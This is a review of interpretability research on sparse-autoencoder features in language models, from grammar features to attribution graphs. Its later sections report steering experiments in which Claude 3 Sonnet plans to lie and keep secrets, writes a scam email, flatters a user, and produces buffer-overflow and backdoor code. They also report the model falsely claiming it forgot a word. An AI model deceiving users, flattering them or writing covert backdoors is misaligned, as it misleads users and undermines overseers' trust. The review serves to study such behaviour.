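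To test this beyond the strongest examples, Yun and colleagues used the Brown corpus, in which every word is labelled with its part of speech. In layer 0, the feature was on average no more active on "left" as a verb than on its other uses. A gap appeared in layer 2 and widened in layer 4. A logistic regression that used only this feature's activation in layer 4 identified the verb with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.5%. A BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech scored 96.3% on the same task, and an older type of tagger scored 94.1%. The comparison slightly favours the feature, because the regression handled only one word, while the taggers must handle all of them. Even so, the feature's activation alone separates the verb from the other uses almost completely, although the dictionary was learned without part-of-speech labels.

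Yun and colleagues describe the feature as "left" in the sense of leaving or exiting, but this test cannot support a label that specific, because the corpus annotations distinguish only the verb from other parts of speech. "Left as a verb" better fits the strongest examples in layer 4, which include a story that a writer had left unfinished, a man who left everything to his son and a government that left thousands unemployed. The label for another low-level feature, "light", is the dictionary definition of the noun for what makes things visible, but the top examples include a light-brown Volkswagen and a light industrial building. Low-level features are not always specific to one word. For example, one that Yun and colleagues label as vegetation is active on passages about trees, plants and grass.

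### Patterns in phrases and sentences

One mid-level feature responds to unit conversions, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". For this and nine other features, Yun and colleagues counted how many of the 200 strongest activations in each of four layers fitted the feature's pattern. The table gives the percentages for six of the ten features.

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
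| Unit conversion in parentheses | 0 | 0 | 64.5 | 95.5 |
| Institution followed by its abbreviation | 0 | 15.5 | 39.0 | 63.0 |
| Consecutive years naming a sports season | 0 | 100 | 85.0 | 95.5 |
| List of nouns | 8.0 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Something unfortunate happened | 94.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| African names | 99.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The unit feature's pattern builds up across layers. In the earlier layers, the feature is active on parts of the pattern, such as numbers and parentheses in football results, journal references and cast lists. Most of its strongest activations fall on conversions only from layer 8 onwards. The patterns in the last two rows, however, are almost complete by layer 4. If these features have the late peak that Yun and colleagues consider typical of the mid level, the peak doesn't mark where the pattern emerged. The importance score measures how strongly a feature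 is active, and a feature can grow stronger without changing what it responds to. It can also change what it responds to, as "left" does, so interpreting the curve requires examples from each layer.

Another mid-level feature responds to strings of adjectives. Yun and colleagues tested it by altering a sentence about an album and recording the feature's activation in layer 8.

| Text | Activation |
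|---|---|
| Original: "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs" | 9.5 |
| Other favourable adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives, such as "annoying" | 8.2 |
| A new sentence that praises a book with three adjectives | 7.9 |
| Three of the adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Three of the adjectives replaced by a token for unknown words | 5.3 |
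| An unrelated sentence containing a quotation mark | 0.0 |

They conclude that the feature is more active the closer a text is to the pattern. The pattern also seems not to be purely grammatical, since substituting neutral adjectives leaves the grammar of the list intact but reduces the activation by about a third. Removing three adjectives shortens the list considerably but reduces the activation less, perhaps because "thrilling" and "silly" still evaluate the songs. Many of the feature's strongest examples come from reviews, so "strings of adjectives that evaluate something" may be a better label. This is tentative, because each condition has only one sentence, but it shows that altered texts can help separate grammar from evaluation. A collection of top-activating examples cannot do this, since the two nearly always occur together in reviews.

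### Repetition and biographies

The high-level features depend on more of the text. One is active where a passage repeats itself, whatever the repeated words are. Its strongest examples include a passage with "can't get you out of my head" twice and a list that repeats similar entries about airline passengers three times. Another is active at the opening of a biography.

Yun and colleagues used a method called LIME to estimate how much each word contributed to these features' activations. LIME repeatedly replaces randomly chosen words with a token for unknown words and records the feature's activation. It then fits a linear model that predicts the activation from which words remain, and each word's weight estimates its contribution. For the biography feature, the person's name, date of birth, family relations and career had high weights. The feature's activation thus depends on several pieces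 of information that other features might detect separately.

Mid-level and high-level features have similar importance curves, so Yun and colleagues separated them by hand, reading the strongest examples of each feature. The distinction is therefore about how much context a feature needs and is not evidence that one kind emerges later than the other. The high-level features also differ in how they are abstract. The repetition feature is broad and almost independent of wording, while the biography feature covers one kind of text with fairly standard contents.

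### Grammar in small generative models

The transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 had only one layer in which to build up features, but some of its features responded to a kind of text rather than to particular words. These kinds included Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, an encoding that writes data as strings of letters and digits.

Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the main Arabic feature was active. Arabic script's share of active tokens rose from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among the strongest. The feature also missed some Arabic text. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a second Arabic feature was active on each of them.

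One of the base64 features responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which a person usually couldn't recognize without decoding them. The researchers arrived at this description after noticing that the feature was particularly active on one token, which stands for six spaces in a row. The model could recognize such strings without decoding them if it learned which fragments are common in encoded text, so the feature may be less abstract than its description sounds.

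Other features responded to a particular token in a particular context. In one of the larger dictionaries, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the", each in different surroundings. A similar feature in the smallest dictionary was most active on "the" in mathematical prose and raised the probability of words such as "denominator" and "latter". It was also active on "this" and "special", which can come before the same words, so it is better described by what it predicts, the rest of a noun phrase in a mathematical text, than by the token that activates it most. Bricken and colleagues could describe every feature of this model both by what activates it and by what it predicts, because the model's only layer is also the last one before the output.

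They also checked whether such features reflect the model or just its input text. When they randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a new dictionary, many of the features were for single tokens. Others were hard to interpret and were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code. In another test, they trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its counterpart in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The text was the same for all these models, so the first result in particular suggests that training gives the model structure that a dictionary can pick up.

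In the same year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained dictionaries on the residual streams of two small multilayer models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They found three features that were active on apostrophes in different contexts. One responded to the apostrophe in forms such as "I'll" and another to the one in "don't". Removing the third from the residual stream weakened the prediction of "s" most. Since "s" is the usual continuation in possessives and in "let's", the text that activates this feature and its effect on predictions support the same label. Another feature was active on tokens inside parentheses and predicted the closing parenthesis.

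Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether features could isolate one piece of grammar. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They replaced feature activations with the activations from a sentence containing a different name, and measured how close the model's predictions came to its predictions for that sentence. To get equally close, they needed to change fewer features than principal components, which are the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. Changing features also altered the activation vector less.

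### Grammatical categories across languages

Plural number and past tense are more abstract than an apostrophe, since languages mark them in very different ways. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such categories in 23 languages. They used Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages.

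For each language and category, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the category from the middle layer's activation vectors. They estimated each sparse feature's effect on the probe by multiplying the change in the feature's activation between two inputs by the slope of the probe's output with respect to that activation. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists between languages.

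The overlap between the lists reached 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features. Two lists of 32 features with this overlap share about 21. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop in accuracy.

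The features were also fairly specific to their category. Two different values, such as masculine gender and past tense, shared 13.9% of their features on average. Masculine and singular shared 40.6%, but many languages express both in a single form, like the French pronoun "il".

These probing results show that a classifier can read grammatical number from the activation vector, but the model may use different features to choose between "is" and "are". Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also clamped features for tense, gender and number while the models translated sentences, and they report that this changed the translations precisely. This is better evidence that the models use these features, although the clamped values may have been well outside the features' normal range.

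### A word, a role or both

The hundred features for "the" raise a question about how a dictionary represents grammar. A feature could stand for a word wherever it occurs, for a grammatical role whatever word fills it, or for a particular word in a particular role. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, approach this through an older theory called tensor product representations. The theory assigns one vector f to each word (the filler) and another vector r to each role, and combines them by multiplication:

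h = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of every entry of f times every entry of r.

Suppose "actor" has the vector (2, 1) and "chef" has (0, 3), while the subject role has (1, 0) and the object role has (0, 1). For "the actor will see the chef", leaving out the verb, the sum of the outer products of each word with its role is a table whose first column is (2, 1) and whose second column is (0, 3). For "the chef will see the actor", the columns swap. Adding the word vectors alone would give (2, 4) for both sentences, which would not distinguish them. Multiplying the table by the vector for the subject role recovers the word that fills it.

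Zhang and McCoy fitted this structure to the activation vectors of three language models and three sentence-embedding models. All the sentences followed the pattern of the example, with 77 possible occupations as subject or object and five possible verbs. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the vectors and checked the features against combinations of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". They measured quality as the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the combination than on one without it. For the language models, the features of ordinary Top-K autoencoders scored between 94% and 98%.

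They also built dictionaries without training an autoencoder, by deriving one feature for each combination of word and role from the fitted vectors for words and roles. For the language models, these features scored between 95% and almost 100%. Across all six models, the constructed dictionaries accounted for 96% of the variance on average. The 159 possible combinations come from only 82 words and three roles. An ordinary sparse dictionary lists "actor as subject" and "actor as object" as separate entries and does not show that they share a word.

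However, the scores do not establish what a single feature represents. A feature that is equally active on "actor" as subject and as object would score about 99% as a detector of "actor as subject", because only about one in 77 randomly chosen sentences in which the actor is not the subject has the actor as object. The experiment also could not identify a feature for a role alone, because every sentence in it has a subject, a verb and an object. Probes could recover the subject and the object separately, so the activation vectors do contain information about which word has which role. Testing whether the features of an ordinary dictionary also distinguish these pairings would require sentences that contain the same words in different roles.

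### Are later layers more abstract?

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) compare layers in the most detail in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They used text in 15 languages and dictionaries trained on the MLP output of each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers. From about two million features, they selected 540 that were frequently active in one language and much less so in the others. A language model wrote the labels, which had a median accuracy of about 75% on detection and fuzzing, where guessing gives 50%.

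Features in the early layers mostly concerned punctuation, function words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as suffixes). In the middle layers, labels referred more often to phrases and clauses, and in the last layers they referred to sentence structure, style and discourse. For example, two English features in the final layer seem to distinguish conversation, with its fillers and hesitations, from formal or factual writing.

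This agrees with the progression in BERT, but the method makes the progression look cleaner than it is. Andrylie and colleagues say that many concepts from earlier layers remain in later ones and that they concentrated on the new concepts. The Russian features in layers 13 to 15 still had much to do with morphology. The label for the formal-writing feature also lists numbers, dates, conjunctions and punctuation, so the feature could respond to those without representing formality. The results may not hold for rarer and more specific features, since every selected feature was active on more than 10% of the tokens in some language.

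The same study found a different pattern for abstraction in the sense of independence from form. Features shared by at least nine of the 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while those specific to one language were most common in the middle and late layers. Andrylie and colleagues also multiplied the directions of the language-specific features by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into scores for the next token. Features from shallow layers tended to favour generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while those from deeper layers increasingly favoured tokens of a particular language. They take this to support an existing account in which early layers convert the text into a representation largely independent of language, middle layers work on that representation, and late layers convert the result into words of the target language.

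So the claim is only partly right. Features in later layers can draw on more of the context, but those close to the output are often tied to particular words again, because a generative model has to end by choosing a token. The feature for words about reputation that Paulo and colleagues found near the output of Gemma 2 9B helps with that choice. The middle of the model is a better place to look for features that are independent of language, and it is where both Brinkmann and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues looked. Neither group examined the other layers in the same way, so their findings show that such features exist in the middle but not that they are most common there.

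The turn towards the output may also explain an early result of Cunningham and colleagues. Their sparse features had much better simulation scores than other kinds of directions in the first layers, but this advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared by the last layer. They suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well in late layers, that the features there may be more complex, or that the features may be better described by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. A low label score in a late layer is therefore poor evidence that a feature is abstract. The feature for closing parentheses also comes from a late layer, and its function is very simple.

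## Concepts that hold across wording, language and medium

Templeton and colleagues describe dozens of candidate abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet, for concepts as varied as programming errors, flattery and betrayal. They trained all three dictionaries on text alone, with no conversations in the format Sonnet uses with people. Researchers can therefore test how far the features generalize beyond that data. Sonnet also accepts images, for example, so they can check whether a feature learned from text responds sensibly to a photograph.

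The dictionaries had millions of features, so the researchers usually searched them by writing a prompt about a particular concept and looking at the most active features. Many of these concerned punctuation or individual words, so the researchers often used several prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them and discarded any that were also active on contrasting prompts. Even a single word activates very different kinds of features. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the largest dictionary was for the bridge itself. The next four were for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. This kind of search can show that a feature exists, but not how typical it is of the dictionary.

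### A feature for errors in code

The most carefully tested abstract feature is one that Templeton and colleagues found in their smallest dictionary and labeled "code error". They began with a short Python function that should add two numbers, `left` and `right`, but misspells the second as `rihgt` when adding them. The feature was active almost continuously once the misspelling appeared. Several simpler labels would also fit this result, but further tests counted against them.

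| Text | Code error feature | Label this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in the languages C and Scheme | Active | Errors in Python |
| The same misspelling in a request for walking directions | Inactive | Spelling mistakes in general |
| Division by zero | Active | Spelling mistakes in code |
| A function that prints a message n times, called with n = −1 | Active | Spelling mistakes in code |

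The result for Scheme is notable because Scheme looks very different from Python, and the features for programming syntax did not generalize to languages that different. Templeton and colleagues suspect that more abstract features tend to cover more programming languages, but this result was the only concrete example they had found.

Other texts that activate the feature include code that writes past the end of an array, adds a string to an integer, asserts that 1 equals 2 or exits with a failure code. Nearly all of these operations stop the program or make it report a failure, so another possible label is "an error message is about to appear". The call with n = −1 is some evidence against this label, because Python runs it without an error and prints nothing. However, the model may have wrongly predicted an error message there.

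To test whether the feature also affects the output, Templeton and colleagues clamped its activation while the model predicted what Python would print. For a correct function that adds 1 and 2, the model normally predicts 3. With the feature at three times its maximum, it instead produced an error message claiming that Python cannot add two integers. For the function with the misspelled variable, the model normally predicts an error message. With the feature at −5 times its maximum, it predicted 3, the value the function would have returned without the mistake. When the researchers also added the symbol that marks a new line of input, the model rewrote the function with the correct spelling. They call this last result "somewhat delicate" because it depended on details of the prompt.

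These experiments show that the feature influences the output and doesn't merely accompany errors. They are weaker evidence about how the model normally detects a mistake. A feature's activation is never negative in ordinary use, so clamping it at −5 times its maximum does more than remove it. The result shows that a strong push in the opposite direction can stop the rest of the model from responding to the error. Setting the activation to zero would test more directly whether detecting the error depends on this feature.

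Templeton and colleagues suspect that Sonnet has many features for different kinds of errors, and they don't claim that this feature covers all of them. The examples don't show how often the feature is active on correct code, or whether it responds to a program that runs normally but computes the wrong answer, such as a sorting function that returns its list in the wrong order.

### Security flaws in code, prose and pictures

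An "unsafe code" feature in the same dictionary is active on both discussions of security flaws and code that contains them. Templeton and colleagues found it by fitting a linear classifier to feature activations on a small set of secure and vulnerable programs. Vocabulary alone would not easily explain both responses, because vulnerable code need not contain any words about security. The dictionary has a separate feature labelled as the word "vulnerability" in the context of security.

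Steering the unsafe code feature makes the model write flawed code. In one test, the model had to complete a C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" into newly reserved memory. The text has 13 characters, but C needs one more byte to mark where it ends. The model normally reserved 14 bytes. With the feature set to five times its maximum, it reserved only 13, so the copy ran past the end of the reserved space (a buffer overflow). It also left out the instruction to release the memory afterwards.

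A "backdoor" feature in the largest dictionary made the model write a program that opens a port and sends the user's input to it. The program was less stealthy than a real backdoor, with helpful comments and a variable called `socket_backdoor`. This may be because the feature's strongest text examples are discussions of backdoors, and a tutorial would name its variables similarly.

Both features also respond to pictures. The unsafe code feature activates on images of people bypassing security measures. The backdoor feature activates on images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for software that records keystrokes, and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These images have little in common with a computer program except the idea of hidden or unauthorized access.

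The evidence from images is still anecdotal, because Templeton and colleagues chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. Such a collection can't show how often the backdoor feature is active on ordinary jewellery. Some features were active on many images regardless of content, so to find those specific to a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the researchers first removed any that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge feature then ranked first, followed by two for San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

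Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature on Wikipedia sentences in other languages, and removed any English text in parentheses so that the feature could not respond to the English name. But a proper name is an easy case, because it refers to the same object in every language and is often transliterated. It would be harder for a feature to detect a security flaw or a veiled threat in both Greek and Vietnamese.

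Templeton and colleagues suggest that this kind of generalization could be useful in practice. If a feature learned from discussions of a danger also responds to actual instances of it, a dictionary might detect harmful behaviour that never occurred in its training data. They call the evidence for this very preliminary.

### Praise, sarcasm and inner conflict

Social concepts such as flattery are harder to test than errors in code, because no formal rules define them. Templeton and colleagues label one feature "sycophantic praise". The examples that activate it most strongly are mostly lines of film dialogue in which people grovel before emperors and masters. Another feature, labelled "sarcastic praise", is active on remarks such as a forum comment telling someone that their massive intellect is wasted on the site.

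Flattery and sarcastic praise use many of the same words, so telling them apart should require more than vocabulary. However, the flattery and sarcastic-praise features come from different dictionaries, and their strongest examples can't show whether each feature is inactive on the other's examples. The kind of text may also help to separate them, since most of the published sarcastic examples come from online forums. One could control for both wording and kind of text by measuring each feature's activation on sincere and sarcastic versions of the same compliment in the same setting.

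Steering with the flattery feature can make the model itself flatter a user, so the feature is not limited to fictional courtiers. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", the model normally replied that the saying is old and well known. With the feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model called the user an "unmatched genius". This result doesn't show that the feature causes flattery when the model isn't steered.

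Another feature responds to inner conflict. Templeton and colleagues looked for its neighbours in the dictionary by measuring the cosine similarity between feature directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. One group of neighbours concerned trade-offs, and close to it was a group for opposing principles and legal conflicts. Features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were further away. This suggests that the arrangement of directions partly reflects meaning, but words may matter too. Near a feature for immunology, the researchers also found a group for immunity in legal and social contexts, separate from the medical groups, although legal immunity has little in common with vaccines beyond the word and the general idea of protection.

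The conflict feature came up again in a test of dishonesty. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model claimed that it had. The conflict feature was active just before this answer. When they clamped it at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

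A request to do something impossible could activate a feature for dilemmas whether or not the model goes on to answer honestly, so the feature's activity does not establish that the model was torn between honesty and obedience. A better test would compare the feature's activity before false and truthful answers to similar requests. The example is still useful because Templeton and colleagues had not expected this feature to be relevant and found it only by looking at which features were active.

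### Deception and power-seeking

The appendix to Templeton and colleagues lists ten features under "deception and social manipulation". They include features for people who trick others, people who are deceived, and someone who gets close to another person for an ulterior motive. One is labeled "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic", which need not involve deception. So the researchers chose the grouping, and the dictionaries do not have a single feature that covers everything a person would call deception.

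Labels for the same feature can also differ greatly in tone. The main text labels one of the ten "treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI system that behaved well while weak turns against people once it is strong enough. The appendix describes the same feature as "People exposing their true goals after a triggering event". Its published examples include a company that changes the terms after buying another, a website that adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. The appendix label fits these examples better and is much less alarming.

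Steering with features from this area can produce the behaviour they represent. Setting a secrecy feature to five times its maximum activation made the model plan, in its reasoning scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret. Setting a scam email feature to ten times its maximum made the model write a message asking for a million dollars, which it normally refused to do. Templeton and colleagues note that such results do not mean the model would behave this way without steering.

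"Scaling Monosemanticity" distinguishes between knowing about lies and actually lying, so a feature that represents lying doesn't by itself show that the model lies. Sonnet's training data surely contained many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots, and a model needs some representation of those things to predict such text well.

A feature that represents harm can also contribute to a refusal. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the reply was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, theft, violence and abuse. (Contribution here estimates how much the prediction would change if the feature were switched off.) A monitor that treated every activation of this feature as a sign of danger would therefore flag refusals like this one.

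Something similar may happen when people ask the model about itself. Questions such as "How do you feel?" activated features for ghosts, for AI that escapes human control and for people who insincerely say they are fine. Templeton and colleagues suggest the model might use features about emotions to say that it has none. They think it is more useful to ask when these features are active, and say their work does not show that any of them is "actually useful for safety".

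Steering of this kind may not require a dictionary. A simpler method is to subtract the average activation vector on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, and to steer along the difference. Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, using only the one or two texts that would have been enough to find the feature. The simpler method worked about as well for gender bias and agreement, but it failed for the other five, which included secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. With more texts, it might do as well as a dictionary or better. The researchers think the main advantage of a dictionary is that it can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, like the inner conflict feature.

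### How large a dictionary has to be

How often a concept occurs in the data strongly affects whether a dictionary contains a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues tested this on 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave the model a phrase naming each concept and had Sonnet label the five most active features on the last token. A person then judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept. For Richard Feynman, the label "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count, but replacing "such as" with "especially" would make it just specific enough.

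In every category, common concepts usually had a feature and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was similar across the categories, and it was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

A live feature here is one that was active at least once in the sample of 10 million tokens. The table gives approximate counts, calculated from the share of features in each dictionary that were never active.

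| Features in the dictionary | Never active | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

A vegetable that comes up once in every 5 million tokens probably has no feature in the first two dictionaries, but probably has one in the largest. The largest dictionary is 32 times the size of the smallest but has only about 11 times as many live features, so it reaches concepts about 11 times rarer. Reaching a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens would take around a billion live features. If training also has to include each concept a certain number of times, the training data must grow in proportion. Templeton and colleagues think they are probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature in Sonnet, and they estimate that finding them all with their methods would take far more computing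 power than training Sonnet did.

It is unclear how this rule applies to abstract concepts. The researchers chose concepts with one unambiguous name and counted how often that name occurred, but this led to some errors even for chemical elements ("lead" is also a verb). Deception has no such name to count. It may be quite frequent if every story in which somebody lies is included, so a small dictionary could have room for a broad deception feature even if it lacks one for a rare vegetable. The features for code errors, unsafe code, inner conflict, sycophantic praise and secrecy all come from the smallest dictionary, which fits this explanation, but the researchers selected them by hand, so they are not a representative sample.

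The model can also represent a concept without a dedicated feature, by combining several others. For example, Templeton and colleagues explain that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The same may be true of abstract concepts. Sarcastic praise could have its own feature in one dictionary but be represented in another by a combination of features for praise and insincerity.

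### Dictionaries for newer models

Later releases provide dictionaries for many more models, but less information about individual abstract concepts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers all sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes dictionaries for every layer, whereas the Sonnet study published results for only one. It uses Matryoshka training, a method meant to help the dictionaries detect more useful concepts.

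The chat models have their own versions of the dictionaries. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made these by further training the ordinary models' dictionaries on real user prompts and the Gemma models' own replies, as they describe in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper on the release. The Sonnet dictionaries had no such conversations in their training data. Including them should make it easier to study flattery or dishonesty in replies to users, where they matter most.

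The announcement gives one example of an abstract feature, which "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails". Its label closely resembles that of the scam email feature in Sonnet, but similar labels are weak evidence that two models from different companies have features for the same concept. Testing this would require running both models on the same emails, including legitimate requests for money, and comparing which emails activate each feature.

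McDougall and colleagues mostly evaluate the dictionaries as a whole. On one of the smaller Gemma models, they found that labels for more frequently active features scored slightly worse on a detection test. This could put broad concepts at a disadvantage, although a feature can also be active often because it mixes unrelated things. They also added a penalty on very frequent features. The strong form of this penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens, so a concept as common as ordinary English prose would have to be split among several features or left out.

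McDougall and colleagues list several basic open questions, including how much the dictionaries miss and how robust claims about the meaning of features are. The team has since "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, its forum post about the release. It still hopes that others will use the dictionaries to investigate strange behaviour in models.

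*Qwen-Scope* extends the same approach to the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It presents the dictionaries mainly as tools for developing models. It also suggests using them to study which features appear when a model reasons through the same problem in different ways, and which reasoning steps affect the answer.

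## Features for functions and intermediate steps

A feature can be active on every sentence about California and still have no influence on what the model writes next. To take part in a computation, it must affect something later in the model, such as another feature or the probability of the next word, and the effect should fit its label. A feature may meet these conditions on one prompt and not on another. Templeton and colleagues found that the California feature in Claude 3 Sonnet had a large effect when the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played. When it had to name his team's biggest rival instead, the features for Bryant and the Lakers had the largest effects, and those for California and Los Angeles had little.

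### A feature for functions that add

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in their smallest dictionary that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on the name `bar` in a program that defines `bar` as x + y, but not in one that defines it as x * y. The name is the same in both programs, so the feature must depend on the definition.

A feature that responded to a nearby plus sign would give the same result. To test this, the researchers wrote two programs that both contained an adding function, `foo`, and a multiplying function, `goo`. Another function, `bar`, called `foo` in one program and `goo` in the other. The feature was active on `bar` only when `bar` called `foo`. Both programs contain a plus sign, so the difference must come from what the called function does.

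The feature also affects the output. When asked for the result of a function that multiplies its two inputs, 1 and 2, the model normally answers 2. With the feature clamped at five times its maximum activation, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This is only one example, and the steering was strong. But the feature was also among the ten with the largest estimated effect when the model computed the result of an adding function without steering.

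All these tests used computer programs, so they do not show whether the feature is active on a sum in a word problem. They therefore support the label "function that adds" better than "addition".

### Attribution and ablation

The most direct way to measure a feature's effect is ablation, which sets its activation to zero at one token and runs the model again. The researcher then looks at how much some output has changed, for example

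m = score("Sacramento") − score("Albany")

where the scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities. Ablation needs a new run for each feature at each token. Attribution is a cheaper estimate:

attributionᵢ = fᵢ(x) · (∇ₓm · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) and dᵢ are again the feature's activation and direction, and the gradient ∇ₓm gives the rate at which m changes with the activation vector. If a feature has an activation of 4, and a small step along its direction raises m at a rate of 0.5 per unit, its attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The same gradient can be used to calculate the attributions of all the features.

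The estimate is exact only if m changes at a constant rate. Suppose m rises until the feature's activation reaches 3, then stays flat. At an activation of 4, the attribution is zero, although removing the feature would lower m. In the examples that Templeton and colleagues studied, attributions and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. Ablation also has a weakness, because removing one of two features changes nothing if either is enough to produce the output.

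One example is the unfinished text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". Two features had the largest effects on how strongly the model favored "sad" over "happy". One responds to people who want time to themselves and was active from the word "alone" onwards. The other responds to sadness and grief and was active on "John feels", although the text never mentions sadness. The most active features also included one for "be" in phrases such as "want to be" and one for the word "alone", which are much closer to the wording.

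### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they influence one another and the output. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method for finding circuits among the features of sparse autoencoders and applied it to subject–verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. A circuit can show whether a model uses grammatical number to choose the verb, which the probes of Brinkmann and colleagues could not show.

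*RelP* (2025), a paper on a different way of estimating effects, repeated the agreement experiment with the same dictionaries for Pythia-70M. It evaluated the circuits on faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left intact, and completeness, which is how much disappears when the circuit is removed. A circuit could do well on faithfulness but badly on completeness if the model has another way to produce the right verb.

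*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the agreement circuits are small, with fewer than 250 nodes in both Pythia-70M and the much larger Gemma 2 2B. But it also cites a later finding that circuits made of ordinary MLP activations can be just as sparse, so small size alone is not a reason to prefer a dictionary.

The better argument is that people can understand the parts well enough to act on them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* removed features that people judged irrelevant to a classifier's task. This worked significantly better than a similar method based on neurons, even though that method had an unfair advantage.

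### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of the residual stream at one layer but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input rather than reconstruct its own input.

MLP(x) ≈ c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

In a transcoder, a feature's direction dᵢ is what it adds to the residual stream, so the transcoder can replace the MLP. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Its companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features in total to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

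They replaced the MLPs with the transcoder but copied the attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, from the original model's run on the same prompt. They also added an error term wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original. With these held fixed, the effect of one feature on the next is easy to calculate. At a single token, and leaving aside the model's rescaling of its vectors, feature i contributes

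fᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

directly to the score of a later feature j, whose encoder weights are eⱼ. If feature i has an activation of 2 and dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, it raises that score by 1. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The researchers removed the weak ones and grouped related features by hand, giving each group a name such as "Texas".

The graph describes the replacement model, so its arrows are only hypotheses about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the features' labels and groups, then tested the hypotheses by changing feature activations in the original model. The way they applied these changes guaranteed that some effects on features in earlier layers would match the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output.

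*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The published cases all come from that quarter, and each captures only a small part of what the model does on the prompt. These cases show that a mechanism exists in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but not how common it is.

### The state between Dallas and Austin

The simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". This answer could come from a memorized link between the two cities or from an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin".

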